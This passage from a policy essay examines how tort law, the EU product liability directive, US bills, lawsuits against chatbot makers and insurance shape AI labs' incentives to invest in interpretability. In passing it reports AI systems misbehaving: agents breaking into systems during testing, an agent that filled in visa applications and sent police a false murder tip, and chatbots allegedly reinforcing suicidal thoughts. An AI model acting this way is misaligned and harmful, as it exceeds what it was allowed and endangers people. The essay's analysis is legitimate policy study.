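Weil (2024) also concedes that liability can't reach every harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, an article for the legal research institute LawAI, he points out that a lab which advances the frontier may cause its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that no court could sensibly hold the first lab liable for what the others then do. He still thinks tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a stopgap until governments regulate. For interpretability, liability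 and regulation go together fairly well, since an inspector can look for a hidden flaw before it has hurt anyone, while liability applies only after someone has been harmed.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud. Models placed on the market before that date stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Member states have to write the directive into national law, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

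A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The developer may have to compile what it has into new documents that a non-expert can follow. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.

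The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. One example the European Union gives is a claimant who would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

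This could change whether a developer gains by understanding its model. Suppose 100 people each claim $1m. A defect caused the harm in 60 of the cases, but nobody can tell which. An interpretability tool would reveal the cause in 30 of those 60 cases and in 20 of the other 40, and the developer would have to disclose the results.

| Rule | Lab pays without the tool | Lab pays with the tool |
|---|---|---|
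| Claimants must prove causation to a high standard | $0 | $30m |
| Court presumes causation when it is likely | $100m | $80m |

The tool costs the lab $30m under the ordinary rule, because it proves 30 claims that would otherwise have failed. Under the presumption, it saves the lab $20m by clearing the model in 20 cases the lab would otherwise have lost. The saving depends on judges trusting the tool, and they would find it hard to trust a natural language autoencoder that invents details.

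An explanation is also useless as a defence when the output was unsafe. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the developer gains nothing by showing which features were active. The directive's recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

One important defence lets a developer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. A lab therefore can't protect itself by staying ignorant, and every published interpretability method that works makes the defence harder to use. This gives labs a reason to adopt each other's methods, but perhaps also a reason not to publish their own.

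The directive leaves out much of the harm frontier labs might cause. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for property they use only for work, or for any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. Financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves count. A developer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive would probably not cover an accident with an unreleased research model.

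### Laws that failed or stalled

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a developer's fault had caused a harmful output. Both companies and individuals could have brought claims under it, including for some losses that the product rules exclude.

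The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, after the agents' break-ins, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new version, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development, when the break-ins happened. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

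California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Even if he had signed it, the bill might have done little for interpretability, because reasonable care is the negligence standard and a lab could have defended itself by showing that it did what other labs did.

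In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. In many states, plaintiffs who allege a defective design already have to describe a reasonable alternative. A model built to be readable would be unlikely to qualify while it needs 100 times as much computing power, but the original model with a probe that needs little extra computing power might. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Senators from both parties have since called for criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

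### The chatbot cases

American courts are applying existing law to chatbots. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In one case, the family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They are suing under strict liability as well as negligence.

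The courts have not decided whether this argument works. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still trying to establish OpenAI's responsibility on 1 December. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. The company and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

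Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite warnings from whistleblowers, the company's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. The states can use that pledge as evidence of deception, which may encourage other companies to promise less.

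None of these claims depends much on interpretability. The families have transcripts that a jury can read. A company that wants to avoid the next lawsuit will mostly pay for better testing and for monitors that notice when a user is in danger. Probes like Google's could make such monitors cheaper, but a lab can build probes without understanding how its model works.

### The incentive not to look

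Lawsuits can also make it risky for a company to understand its own model. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant internal documents. A report describing a dangerous tendency in the model would help prove that the company could have foreseen the harm, and if the company did nothing about the tendency, the jury might add punitive damages.

A defendant often wants to show that it didn't know about a danger. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence would be much weaker if an interpretability probe had flagged the conversations as dangerous and nobody had acted on the alert.

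Suppose a lab suspects that its model has a flaw that will cause $200m of harm. Few victims could prove anything, so the lab expects to pay only $50m. Fixing the flaw would cost $80m. If the lab investigates, confirms the flaw and doesn't fix it, the victims will get hold of the report and the expected payment will rise to $150m. A lab that investigates will therefore choose to fix the flaw. Not investigating saves the lab $30m but leaves society $120m worse off.

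If the lab had to pay the full $200m whether or not it knew, it would look for the flaw and fix it. The incentive not to look therefore comes mainly from the negligence standard and the difficulty of proving a claim. The EU's presumptions reduce this incentive, because a court can find against a developer even if it has no internal report to disclose.

Ignorance carries some legal risk even in the United States. A company is negligent if it should have known about a danger, and an email advising against an investigation would be damaging evidence in court. But what a company should have known depends on what careful companies look for. Because interpretability is an immature method, a lab can just never start the research, without anyone having to advise against it in writing.

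There is little direct evidence that AI labs avoid looking for problems in their models, though successful avoidance would leave little evidence. Anthropic searched its old logs in 2026 and found that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months after the events, apparently because it had just discovered them. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered frontier labs to disclose any such incidents. Anthropic also published its measurements of how often Claude recognises a test. Both examples are evidence that labs sometimes look for problems, but lawyers at competing labs can also see from them what consequences looking can have.

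### What privilege and safe harbours could do

A company can ask its lawyers to run an investigation and then claim legal privilege. Privilege protects the lawyers' advice and communications but not the underlying facts, and courts often reject the claim for work the company would have done anyway. On that basis, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach in 2020. Interpretability research is routine work at a large lab, so most of it would be hard to protect. Keeping the results privileged would also prevent researchers from publishing them, which would eliminate much of the social return.

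Since 2005, US law has kept safety reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, though patients can still use their ordinary medical records. Lawmakers could create a similar protection for exploratory findings that an AI lab shares with an approved evaluator, while still letting victims use transcripts and other records.

In the example above, protection would bring the lab's expected payment back to $50m after it found the flaw, so it would have no financial reason to fix the flaw for $80m. But a lab usually doesn't know in advance how much a repair will cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $30m or $80m. Without protection, the lab has to make the repair either way, so looking for the flaw costs it $55m on average. This is more than the $50m it expects to pay if it doesn't look, so it has no financial reason to look. With protection, it can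 make the $30m repair but decline the $80m one and face the $50m expected payment instead. Looking then costs $40m on average, so the lab looks and fixes the flaw half the time.

Requiring the lab to repair whatever it finds would bring back the original problem, because looking for flaws would again cost $55m. The lab would need an incentive to look, such as a legal limit on damages for flaws that it properly looked for but missed. That limit would reduce victims' compensation. Strict liability with a narrow protection for research seems better, since it would give the lab a reason both to look for flaws and to repair those it found.

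### Insurers

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents could charge less for a safer model, so the developer could recover part of its interpretability spending each year through lower premiums. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, did something similar when it sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. But boilers exploded often enough to provide statistics, and an inspector could recognise a corroded plate, whereas an insurer of AI models may lack both accident statistics and a reliable way to spot a dangerous model.

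Many insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in several other kinds of liability policy. An exclusion leaves the whole risk with the developer or its customer, which preserves their incentive to be careful but also means that no insurer is checking the model.

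Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests. These insurers mainly measure what a system does, and none is publicly known to charge less because a developer can explain its model's internal workings.

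The amounts insured are also small for a frontier lab. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300m is 1.5% of the loss in the $20bn accident. If an interpretability method cut the chance of that accident from 3% to 2%, the insurer would expect to save $3m, so it could not offer a discount close to the programme's $10m cost. Weil's compulsory insurance would allow a larger discount because the policies would be larger, if insurers were willing to sell them.

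Insurers would also need a way to tell whether an interpretability programme is useful or merely expensive. They would most likely start with probes, because they could ask how many alerts the probes raised, how many of those were real, and which incidents the probes missed.
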